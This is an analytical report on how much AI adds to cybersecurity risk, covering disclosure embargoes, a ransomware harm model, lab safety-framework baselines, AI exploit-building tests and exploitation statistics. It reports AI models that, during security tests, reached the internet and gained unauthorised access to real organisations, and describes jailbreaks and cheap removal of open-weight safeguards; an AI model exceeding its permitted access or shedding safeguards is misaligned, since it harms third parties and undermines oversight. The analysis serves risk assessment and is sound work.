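Bagnall made the best case for coordination, arguing that language models also make it easier to turn a published fix into an exploit, so it matters more than before that everyone can install the fix at the same time. Greg Dahlman, another developer in the discussion, argued that AI had made flaws much easier to find without making them equally easy to fix, and that dropping embargoes wouldn't change this. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that he also argued that an embargo of at most 14 days is far shorter than the time it takes to train a new model, so a secret that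 someone types into a chatbot is unlikely to reach other users through training before the embargo ends.

Some participants doubted that duplicates were such a problem. One objection, as Stanley summarised it, was that searching with a public model is slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find a flaw with the same model is like saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. ROI AI (2026), which had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack, said that Stanley hadn't called any of them duplicates. It also objected that OpenStack had made public one of the serious issues it reported, and said it wouldn't have reported the flaw had it known this would happen. If many finders feel the same way, abandoning embargoes could mean developers hear about fewer flaws.

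Both sides can cite Dirty Frag as evidence. Linux developers review fixes in public, so Kim's proposed patches had been on an open mailing list for about a week when Linux distributors received a private warning on May 7. The embargo was supposed to last until May 12, but on May 7 a developer called Trevor, who did not know about it, read the public fix for one of the flaws and published an exploit. Trevor told iTnews that no AI was involved. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, James (2026) thought the episode showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

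Kim had agreed to publish everything if the secret got out, and did so that day. This gave defenders a full account to work from, but most Linux distributors had no update ready. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reported the next day that one of the two flaws still had no patch.

The case for an embargo depends mostly on its length. In BUSBY's records, fewer than 1% of flaws became public within a typical 90 days, so waiting two weeks for a fix carried very little risk. If others now find the same flaw within days, waiting two weeks is risky. But a duplicate report shows only that an attacker could have found the flaw, while a published fix shows every attacker where to look. A short embargo therefore still seems worthwhile if developers can keep the fix private and use the time to prepare updates.

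It makes less sense for programs that update themselves overnight. Bagnall has colleagues whose full-time job seems to be planning OpenStack upgrades, while their own computers install new versions of smaller programs automatically. He doubts that all these projects should handle security reports the same way.

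## How can AI's added risk be measured?

Duplicate bug reports and cheaper searches for flaws suggest that AI is changing computer security, but they don't show how much harm it adds. Researchers have tried to measure this with checklists, which test whether an argument about AI risk is complete, and with numerical models, which estimate the harm in dollars.

### A checklist for claims about AI

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. The paper is about open models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, but the steps work for other AI systems too. One of its examples is using AI to search software for vulnerabilities.

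1. Name the threat and the attackers. Here, lone hackers, small groups or states use AI to automate the search for flaws.
2. Describe the risk without the AI. Attackers had automated such searches for years, for instance with fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it.
3. Describe the defences that already exist. Companies search their own software with the same tools, pay bug bounties, and layer their protections so that one flaw is rarely enough.
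4. Look for evidence that the AI adds to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used open models this way.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Models can help them too, for example by extending fuzzers to more of a program's code.
6. State the assumptions. The example assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will pay to use them, and that better models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

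They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also checked seven earlier studies of AI misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete.

The conclusion is now more dated than the steps. Google has since found a criminal's zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop, and the National Academies expect attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term, so the answers to steps four and six have probably changed. Even in 2024, a lack of known cases was weak evidence of low risk, because criminals rarely publish their methods. But the list makes it easy to see which part of the argument needs updating. The steps can't reveal threats nobody has thought of, and they don't include weighing a model's risks against its benefits.

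*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) grades each stage of an attack separately, by whether AI had shown no effect, had worked only in research, had appeared in a few real attacks, or was in large-scale use. These grades are more informative than a single verdict on "AI cyberattacks", but they show only that attackers use AI, which might not cause any extra harm. They also go out of date quickly. The paper left out the search for weaknesses in cryptographic protocols because this was beyond AI's abilities, and the next year Claude found its attack on HAWK.

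### The price of ransomware without AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine attack scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The expected harm in a scenario is

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In one scenario, gangs of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a known flaw in software that faces the internet, steal the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The researchers estimated the harm without AI as follows:

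| Input | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | Mostly judgement, with some survey figures |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | Judgement, from three rough calculations |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Judgement about nine stages |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | Mostly surveys of victims |

To estimate the number of gangs, they started from LockBit, a ransomware service that had about 190 affiliates (gangs that rent the software) at its peak. They assumed that eight large services had 700 affiliates in total, and that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of this size, and that 40% of the remaining gangs both stole and encrypted data. A survey had found that 29% of ransomware attacks began with an exploit, so they applied that share to the gangs that were left. This gave about nine gangs,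 which they rounded to ten.

Several of these numbers are uncertain. Published figures for how often ransomware attacks involve data theft range from 30% to 96%, and using 96% would more than double the number of gangs. The researchers consider 1 to 40 gangs plausible. With everything else unchanged, that range would put the annual harm between about $10 million and $410 million.

They estimated the gang's attempts per year in three ways: 150 from its working time, 350 from known successes per criminal, and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated. They chose 200, giving most weight to working time. The 350 estimate is based on a success rate of about 10%. With the 6.4% rate they use elsewhere, it would be closer to 550.

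The chance of success is the product of nine probabilities, from breaking in (60%) and running malicious code (50%) to encrypting the files (80%):

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

Because the overall chance is the product of nine probabilities, it would more than double if AI raised each of them by a tenth.

The damage figure has the best data behind it. Recovery costs about $650,000, according to a survey of companies. The average ransom is about $550,000, but only 30% of victims pay, which adds $165,000. Rounding the damage to $0.8 million gives

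10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

That is 128 successful attacks. About four-fifths of the harm is recovery cost, which the criminals never receive, so counting only their profits would leave out most of the harm.

The researchers checked this result against total ransom payments. The scenario's 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year, so about 3,000 criminals worldwide would collect $600 million, fairly close to an estimate of $813 million for 2024. This gives some support to the scenario's income per gang, but it doesn't test the number of gangs, because the worldwide total would be the same with one gang or forty.

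### Adding AI to the model

The researchers connected the stages in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another. The chance of passing each stage depends on having passed the previous one and, for most stages, on how well the attacker's AI does on one of two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. A computer draws a value for each input from the range an expert finds plausible, calculates the total harm, and repeats this 100,000 times to produce a spread of possible totals.

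Nobody has measured how a test score translates into successful crime, so this part relies on expert judgement. Nine security experts estimated AI's effect on the small-business scenario, discussed their answers, and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. They also had it estimate the small-business scenario for comparison, and published the resulting values.

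The table multiplies Claude's most likely values in the same simple way as the baseline:

| | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Harm per year (before rounding the inputs) | $102 million | $260 million | $590 million |

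On these figures, the AI of late 2025 adds about $160 million a year, mainly because more attempts succeed. Models have improved a lot since then, so the middle column is out of date.

The full simulation gives a most likely total of $103 million with the AI of late 2025. The difference between this and the $102 million baseline doesn't measure AI's added risk, because the simulation's figure is the peak of a very lopsided spread, while the baseline comes from simple multiplication. The spread is more informative, with its middle 90% running from $9 million to $1.7 billion, roughly a 200-fold range.

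The human experts expected much larger increases than Claude did, in some comparisons more than ten times larger. In two of the other scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI reduces the harm in the model. The researchers think this is partly because Claude's ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the expensive cases and lowered the average. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

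The model also leaves out new defences, which could make its estimates too high. It is based on the assumption that criminals can get around AI companies' safeguards. It also works poorly for attacks that don't happen yet, because any percentage increase on zero attackers is still zero.

Breaking the estimate into parts is mainly useful because it shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks $102 million is too low has to say whether there are more gangs, more attempts, more successful attacks or costlier successful attacks, and can then look for evidence on that point.

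### Baselines in company and EU rules

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly don't estimate harm in dollars. They set thresholds for dangerous abilities and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. Each threshold needs a comparison, and the comparisons differ:

| Framework and date | Operative words | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological threats, 2025 | "baseline of tools available in 2021" | A fixed past year |
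| OpenAI, cyberattacks, 2025 | "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Present obstacles, no year given |
| Anthropic, misuse, 2023 | "non-AI baselines" | A person with search engines or textbooks |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks, 2025 | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm without the model's help |
| EU code of practice, cyberattacks, 2025 | "significantly lowering barriers to entry" | Present barriers, no year given |

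OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a clearer baseline for biology than for hacking. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company prioritises risks that are, among other things, "net new". Its "High" level is for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and "Critical" is for those that could open new ones, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025). A model that only makes ordinary ransomware more common could therefore count as "High".

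These rules keep changing. Anthropic has revised its policy several times since 2023. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of it to the EU code and a Californian law. OpenAI later said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in a coming model. Soon after that, in August, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

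### When the baseline moves

Under an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reached the threshold if it cut the cost of a serious cyberattack at least tenfold. A company that compares each model only with the last could miss such a cut. If four successive models each halve the cost, it falls sixteenfold overall, but no single model reaches the threshold.

Comparing a model with its rivals can hide the same change. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that the "incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The EU code also lets companies skip some outside testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed.

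The argument for this is that withholding a model does little good if criminals can already use an equally capable one. That is often true of a single release. But if five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that removing its own would barely reduce the harm, even though removing all five would reduce it a lot. OpenAI's clause has conditions, including that the company announce any change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Those conditions limit how far competition can weaken safeguards, but the company with the weakest safeguards can still lower the standard for everyone else.

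Companies could avoid much of the problem by reporting two comparisons, one with the models already available and one with a fixed point before capable AI.

### When the baseline stays in the past

Analysts who use a fixed baseline can attribute changes to AI that it didn't cause. In surveys cited in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. An analyst who used 2024 as the baseline and attributed every later change to AI would conclude that AI had halved the average payment. Police raids, better backups and the price of cryptocurrency can all affect such figures.

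One remedy is to compare crimes that AI helps with a lot to crimes it barely affects. If the first kind rises by 40% and the second by 25%, AI might account for the 15-point difference. This works only if both would have risen at the same rate without AI, which is hard to check.

A baseline of old tools, like OpenAI's for biology, largely avoids this difficulty. Researchers can run a trial today in which two groups attempt the same task and only one has the model. Because both groups work during the same period, changes in policing or the price of cryptocurrency don't affect the result. But the trial measures success at a task, not harm in the world, and nobody can recruit a spy agency's best team to attack real targets.

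The ransomware model's baseline has the opposite weakness. Much of its data comes from years when criminals already had chatbots, which the researchers argue were too weak to matter much. If they are wrong, the baseline includes some of AI's harm, and the estimate of added risk is too low.

### When the average hides disasters

Suppose that ordinary cyberattacks cost a country $1 billion a year, and that there is a 1% chance each year of an attack costing $20 billion. The possible disaster adds $200 million to the average annual loss, for a total of $1.2 billion. If AI doubles the chance of the disaster but also helps defenders cut ordinary losses by $200 million, the average is still $1.2 billion. A government that looked only at the average would miss the increased risk of catastrophe.

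Google DeepMind's "expected harm" is an average of this kind, and so are the totals in the ransomware model. In principle an average includes disasters, but the experts had to allow for them by intuition when they estimated the damage from a typical attack. The researchers suggest modelling extreme losses separately and reporting the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. That chance is difficult to estimate because there are few examples. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion of damage in 2017, but one such attack is little evidence of how often to expect others.

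## How much skill and money does an attack need now?

Before language models could help, four people needed about six to nine months, or two to three years of combined work, to build a full exploit chain for Google's Chrome browser. The Hacker News quotes this estimate from Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at the security firm XBOW. Chrome is one of the harder targets because it runs code from web pages inside two nested sandboxes, and an attacker must escape both. Simpler exploits took less time. BUSBY's researchers needed a median of 22 days once they had an exploitable flaw, but they were specialists too.

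Several companies and a British government institute have tested how much of this work AI can do. Their results are hard to compare because the models had different starting points and different amounts of human help.

### An exploit by morning

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, by giving the model the code of real open-source programs in isolated environments and asking it to look for vulnerabilities. *The Zero-Day Monster* reports that the model found thousands of zero-days, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. The model also wrote a browser exploit that chained four flaws to escape both sandboxes.

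According to CFR, a US think tank, Anthropic said that engineers "with no formal security training" could ask the model to find a serious flaw overnight and wake up to a complete exploit. But these engineers were competent programmers at an AI company and presumably had colleagues who had set up the tests, so a casual hacker may achieve less with the model's help.

At the time, outsiders could check very little of this. The AI Track's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Preview With Technical Security Findings From Project Glasswing* reports that over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic was keeping the details private. The claims look more solid now, because Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to the model and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

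The model improved most at building exploits. It produced 181 working Firefox exploits, compared with two by Claude Opus 4.6, and made partial progress in 29 more attempts.

### Six days in August

XBOW's team built the six-day Chrome exploit chain with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was already on public sale. The chain used three previously unknown flaws and could run code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. Google fixed the flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, its top reward for a Chrome exploit.

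People did much more here than in Anthropic's overnight tests. AI agents searched Chrome's code, tested ideas and wrote the first drafts of the exploit. The researchers chose where to look, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to combine. Only one researcher, Dolan-Gavitt, worked with the agents on the winning chain, but somebody without his knowledge would probably have struggled to tell which results were worth pursuing.

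The six days also followed months of practice. XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. That first chain may be a better guide to what a skilled team could do starting from scratch. Even the later attempt nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws, but the team had a spare ready to replace it.

XBOW spent about $40,000 on AI over the six days, not counting salaries or the earlier work. A thief who makes $1.50 per attempt, as in the earlier invented example, would need about 27,000 targets to cover that. Few programs have enough users to make such an attack worthwhile, but Chrome has billions.

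Finding a single flaw can be far cheaper. By September, the cost of Xint's cheapest successful search for one Chrome flaw had fallen to about $4. A typical search may cost much more, and Xint has an interest in reporting low costs because it sells such searches.

### Five chains from an unreleased model

In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an internal research model had built in the lab. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) sets out what each one needs in order to work:

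| Target | What the attack does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs code on the computer | The user visits a malicious page |
| Safari | Reads the user's data on other sites, such as email | The user visits a malicious page |
| Android phone | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | The attacker has the phone |
| Windows server | Crashes the server and can keep it down | The server accepts the newest type of web connection |
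| Linux server | Takes full control | The server uses an optional networking feature |

These attacks would be useful to different people. The Android attack would suit a phone thief or a police force that seizes phones, but it can't reach a million people at once. The Linux attack needs no action from the victim and gives complete control, but it only works on servers with the right feature turned on. Anthropic reported all the flaws before publishing, and the makers have fixed them.

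The same model also found many flaws that could be used in other exploit chains. Anthropic reported 62 Chrome flaws to Google, all rated high or critical, and 13 of them allowed a sandbox escape. An attacker with that many flaws could swap in another whenever Google fixed one, as XBOW did.

Anthropic says the work took "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but it doesn't say what people did at each step. Google's release notes credit some of the fixes to "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude". This could mean Ge did a good deal of the work, or just be the usual way to credit a person who used a tool.

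### Breaking into a whole network

An exploit may get an attacker into one computer, but the valuable data is often on another. The attacker then has to explore the network, gain more access and recover when something fails. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can do this by having them attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges, on their own.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences and has a planted way in. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it.

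The third, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders didn't deliberately leave a way in, so they couldn't be sure one existed.

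| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | | |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, or 3 of 10 in a later report | | |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | | |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
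| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The earlier GPT-5.5 figure comes from *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds* (gentic news). An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that models went from completing an easy network some of the time in April to completing a much harder one every time less than eight months later. Without help during the runs, they formed theories about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

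XBOW broke Chrome using GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that failed every attempt on Zero Energy. The tasks were different, and the institute says the model might have succeeded with more time or better prompting. Even so, a model that fails on its own can evidently be very useful to an expert.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company in some important ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network had automatic security controls but no security team to notice and respond to an attack. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so although they had no passwords, they effectively began with a foothold inside the network. The institute plans to test breaking in from outside separately.

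Other conditions made the test harder. The models had no internet access, and they couldn't send phishing emails because the network had no employees. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems, which left fewer ways in but less to search through.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Building a secure network is a different job from breaking into one, so the five months it took to build the range are a poor comparison for those five hours, though some news coverage made it. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but they were all against the same network, so its success rate on other networks could be much lower.

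OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest risk level. OpenAI says a model can qualify by inventing and carrying out a complete new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but had no success against "fully hardened targets". The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, which is more than most companies do but less than a bank or a spy agency might.

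### Would $168 be worth it to a criminal?

In the ransomware scenario for small businesses, a successful attack brings in about $165,000 on average, and 6.4% of attempts succeed. If an attacker spent $168 on AI for every attempt, the AI would cost about $2,600 per successful attack, which is under 2% of the money the attack brings in.

Saving labour might matter more to the gang than the price of the AI. In the scenario, ten people make 200 attempts a year, about one per person every two and a half weeks. If a model did most of the work inside the network overnight, each person could target many more companies. But $168 is far too expensive for someone who steals $2 at a time from ordinary users.

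The gang would still have to negotiate with victims, collect the money and hide where it came from. No exploit test or cyber range measures those steps. The $168 also pays for a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and OpenAI doesn't sell that version to the public.

### Harder targets than the ones in the tests

Security teams can stop an attack after it has begun, so a model that can break in also needs to stay hidden. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of network attack tasks but only 52% of evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. An attack that had to get past three separate alarms, with a 52% chance each time, would succeed about one time in seven.

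Many small firms have nobody watching for attacks at night or at weekends, so the lack of defenders in Zero Energy is fairly realistic for them. Their networks are probably also less secure than Zero Energy was. The result is much weaker evidence about large companies that pay people to watch their networks around the clock.

Models may also do worse on flaws they haven't seen before. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw and tests whether it can build a complete exploit for it. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version but 39% on one rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, the lower score is probably a better guide to how it would do against up-to-date software.

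Accidental breaches provide some evidence that these skills carry over to real targets. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. OpenAI's models had got into Hugging Face earlier that month. These organisations weren't expecting an AI attack, but that is true of most victims.

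### Getting past the provider

The safeguards on commercial models are a real but imperfect obstacle to criminals. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But similar attempts tend to fail for the same reason, and OpenAI can close the account of someone who keeps trying. A long attack also needs a lot of help from the model, so one lucky answer won't be enough. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security workers and monitors their use too. A criminal who stole one of their accounts would still have to avoid being noticed.

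None of this applies to open-weight (downloadable) models, because the developer can't see what a user does with the model or take it back.

### Five months behind

The Chinese company Zhipu AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested both models, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, using flaws in open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor in none.

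In another trial, GLM-5.3 spent a day looking for flaws in a popular browser, with less than an hour of attention from a researcher. It found several that were previously unknown and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This took far less human effort than XBOW's chain, but reading files gives an attacker less than running code on the whole machine.

GLM-5.3 has some safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got around them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Few criminals would need to pay that, since other people have already put unrestricted versions online, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le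 modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026).

Le Fil IA also reports Anthropic's finding that a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. That is about a two-thousandth of the $40,000 XBOW spent, but the two figures probably cover very different amounts of work. XBOW's money paid for six days of searching, drafting and dead ends, and produced a chain that broke every layer of Chrome's protection.

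Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and benefits commercially from the idea that powerful models need a careful owner. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. High test scores don't show that criminals use the model much. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it by October 6.

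GLM-5.3 had also only caught up with April's best model. Its 12% on ExploitBench is far below GPT-6 Astra's 100%, and differences in how the two companies ran the test are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If open-weight models again take five months to catch up, one that can solve Zero Energy will be available to download in about April 2027. One earlier case is weak evidence for that date, and open-weight developers may find this step harder than the last.

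Defenders will be able to download the same model. A company could use it to attack a copy of its own network without applying to OpenAI for special access, and could repeat the test after every major change. It would then have to fix what the model found, which takes most organisations much longer than a 15-hour attack.

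## Have real attacks changed since capable models arrived?

Before 2026, the number of zero-days seen in real attacks was fairly steady. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and Charrier and colleagues put the yearly total at between 60 and 100 for about five years. Criminals had chatbots for the last three of those years, but they were poor at writing exploits, so these totals are a reasonable stand-in for the baseline.

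Small changes in such counts mean little. The count of zero-days in phone operating systems rose from nine in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because attackers needed more flaws to reach the same goal, and partly because researchers recovered more complete exploit chains, where in earlier years they had sometimes found only one flaw. Neither reason means that attackers broke into more phones.

### More attacks on known flaws

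In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a study of flaws and attacks since January 2025. It recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. The table combines figures from Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, with monthly averages worked out from them:

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
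|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 127 | 141 |
| The same, per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| N-days per month (rough estimate) | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk, per month | 2.3 | 9.4 |

The n-day row comes from subtracting the zero-days from the total:

2025: 127 − (12 × 8) = 31 n-days

2026: 141 − (8 × 11) = 53 n-days in eight months

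This estimate is rough because Google rounded the monthly averages. If 2025 had 90 zero-days, as in Google's annual review, it had 37 n-days, or about three a month. Either way, attacks on n-days seem to have at least doubled. N-days account for about four of the seven extra exploited flaws a month, and zero-days for the other three.

Google later reported 22 zero-days for August alone (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). If the average of 11 includes August, the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, not much above 2025, and much of the rise would come from one month. A single method of attack can also add more than one zero-day to the count. In late August, attackers used two together against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Still, an average of 11 a month makes 88 by the end of August, and 2026 will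 almost certainly finish above 100.

AI could plausibly explain the growth in n-days, because a language model can compare the old and new versions of a patched program much faster than a person can. Google's researchers say only that it is "possible" that attackers find this easier than looking for new zero-days.

Attackers also had far more known flaws to choose from. Monthly CVEs rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Greig (2026), a reporter at The Record, notes that a few companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, accounted for many of the new entries. CVE submissions to the US government's vulnerability database had already grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, so much of this trend predates AI that can find flaws well.

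Google saw attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. That share will probably grow, since attackers had only days or weeks to use the flaws disclosed in August. But attackers still seem to ignore most new flaws, even though the number of CVEs has doubled.

### How much faster are the attacks?

The security firm VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the firm added 495 of them in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. Over the same period, the number of new CVEs grew by 45%.

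The median time between a CVE's publication and its addition to the list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. The median covers only flaws that attackers exploited, including some that were many years old, so the drop doesn't mean that defenders have 40 fewer days before attackers exploit a typical new flaw. The median could also have fallen because people reported attacks sooner.

The full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), sorts the exploited flaws by how soon evidence of an attack appeared. The table halves the totals for 2025 so that both columns cover six months:

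| First evidence of an attack | 2025, average for six months | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days after | 40 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days after | 114 | 156 |
| More than a year after | 160 | 148 |
| Total | 442 | 495 |

Attacks that began before anyone published the flaw became slightly less common, while attacks in the month after publication nearly doubled. That is what would happen if attackers had become better at turning patches and advisories into exploits but not at finding flaws first, and it also fits Google's n-day figures. But the difference is only 35 flaws in six months, and AI is one of several possible causes.

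Garrity is less worried. He concludes that the effect of AI on attacks has been "real but modest" and that people have overhyped it. By his count, attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws made public in early 2026 within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. His data end in June, though, so they miss the August jump in zero-days and the automated attacks that Google described in November.

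### Do attackers prefer flaws that AI found?

Garrity also collected 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. He compares this with 1.4% for all vulnerabilities and sees no sign that AI-found flaws are more dangerous.

The comparison is a bit generous to AI, because the 1.4% comes from dividing all 495 additions to the list, many of them old flaws, by the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in those six months. The AI-found flaws are presumably mostly recent, so comparing them with other recent flaws would be fairer. Attackers exploited about 200 of the 35,000 (0.6%) within a month. A longer period would raise that figure, but attackers may well be exploiting AI-found flaws more often than others of the same age.

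Chance could also explain much of the gap. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.2%.

A higher rate could result from people's choice of which software to search, rather than from anything special about the flaws AI finds. In Google's data, half of the flaws that AI probably found let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google's researchers think that choice largely explains the difference. A company that pays for an expensive search will usually aim it at the software that protects its network, which also interests attackers.

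Most of what AI has found isn't in these figures. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, the scheme that gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what will happen when software makers publish fixes for the rest.

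### Why do the two firms disagree?

VulnCheck's rate of 1.4% is about six times Google's 0.23%. Part of the gap arises because Google counts flaws that became public and were attacked in the same period, while VulnCheck counts any flaw added to its list, even one that was ten years old. Counting only attacks within a month of publication lowers VulnCheck's rate to about 0.6%.

The rest probably comes from how widely each firm looks. VulnCheck gathers reports from many sources, 79 of which were the first to report at least one attack. A third of the exploited flaws it lists were in software for running websites, mostly WordPress add-ons, and two firms that specialise in WordPress security were the first to report 90 of the 495. VulnCheck also runs decoy machines to attract attackers, where it saw attacks on 61 of the flaws. Only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue.

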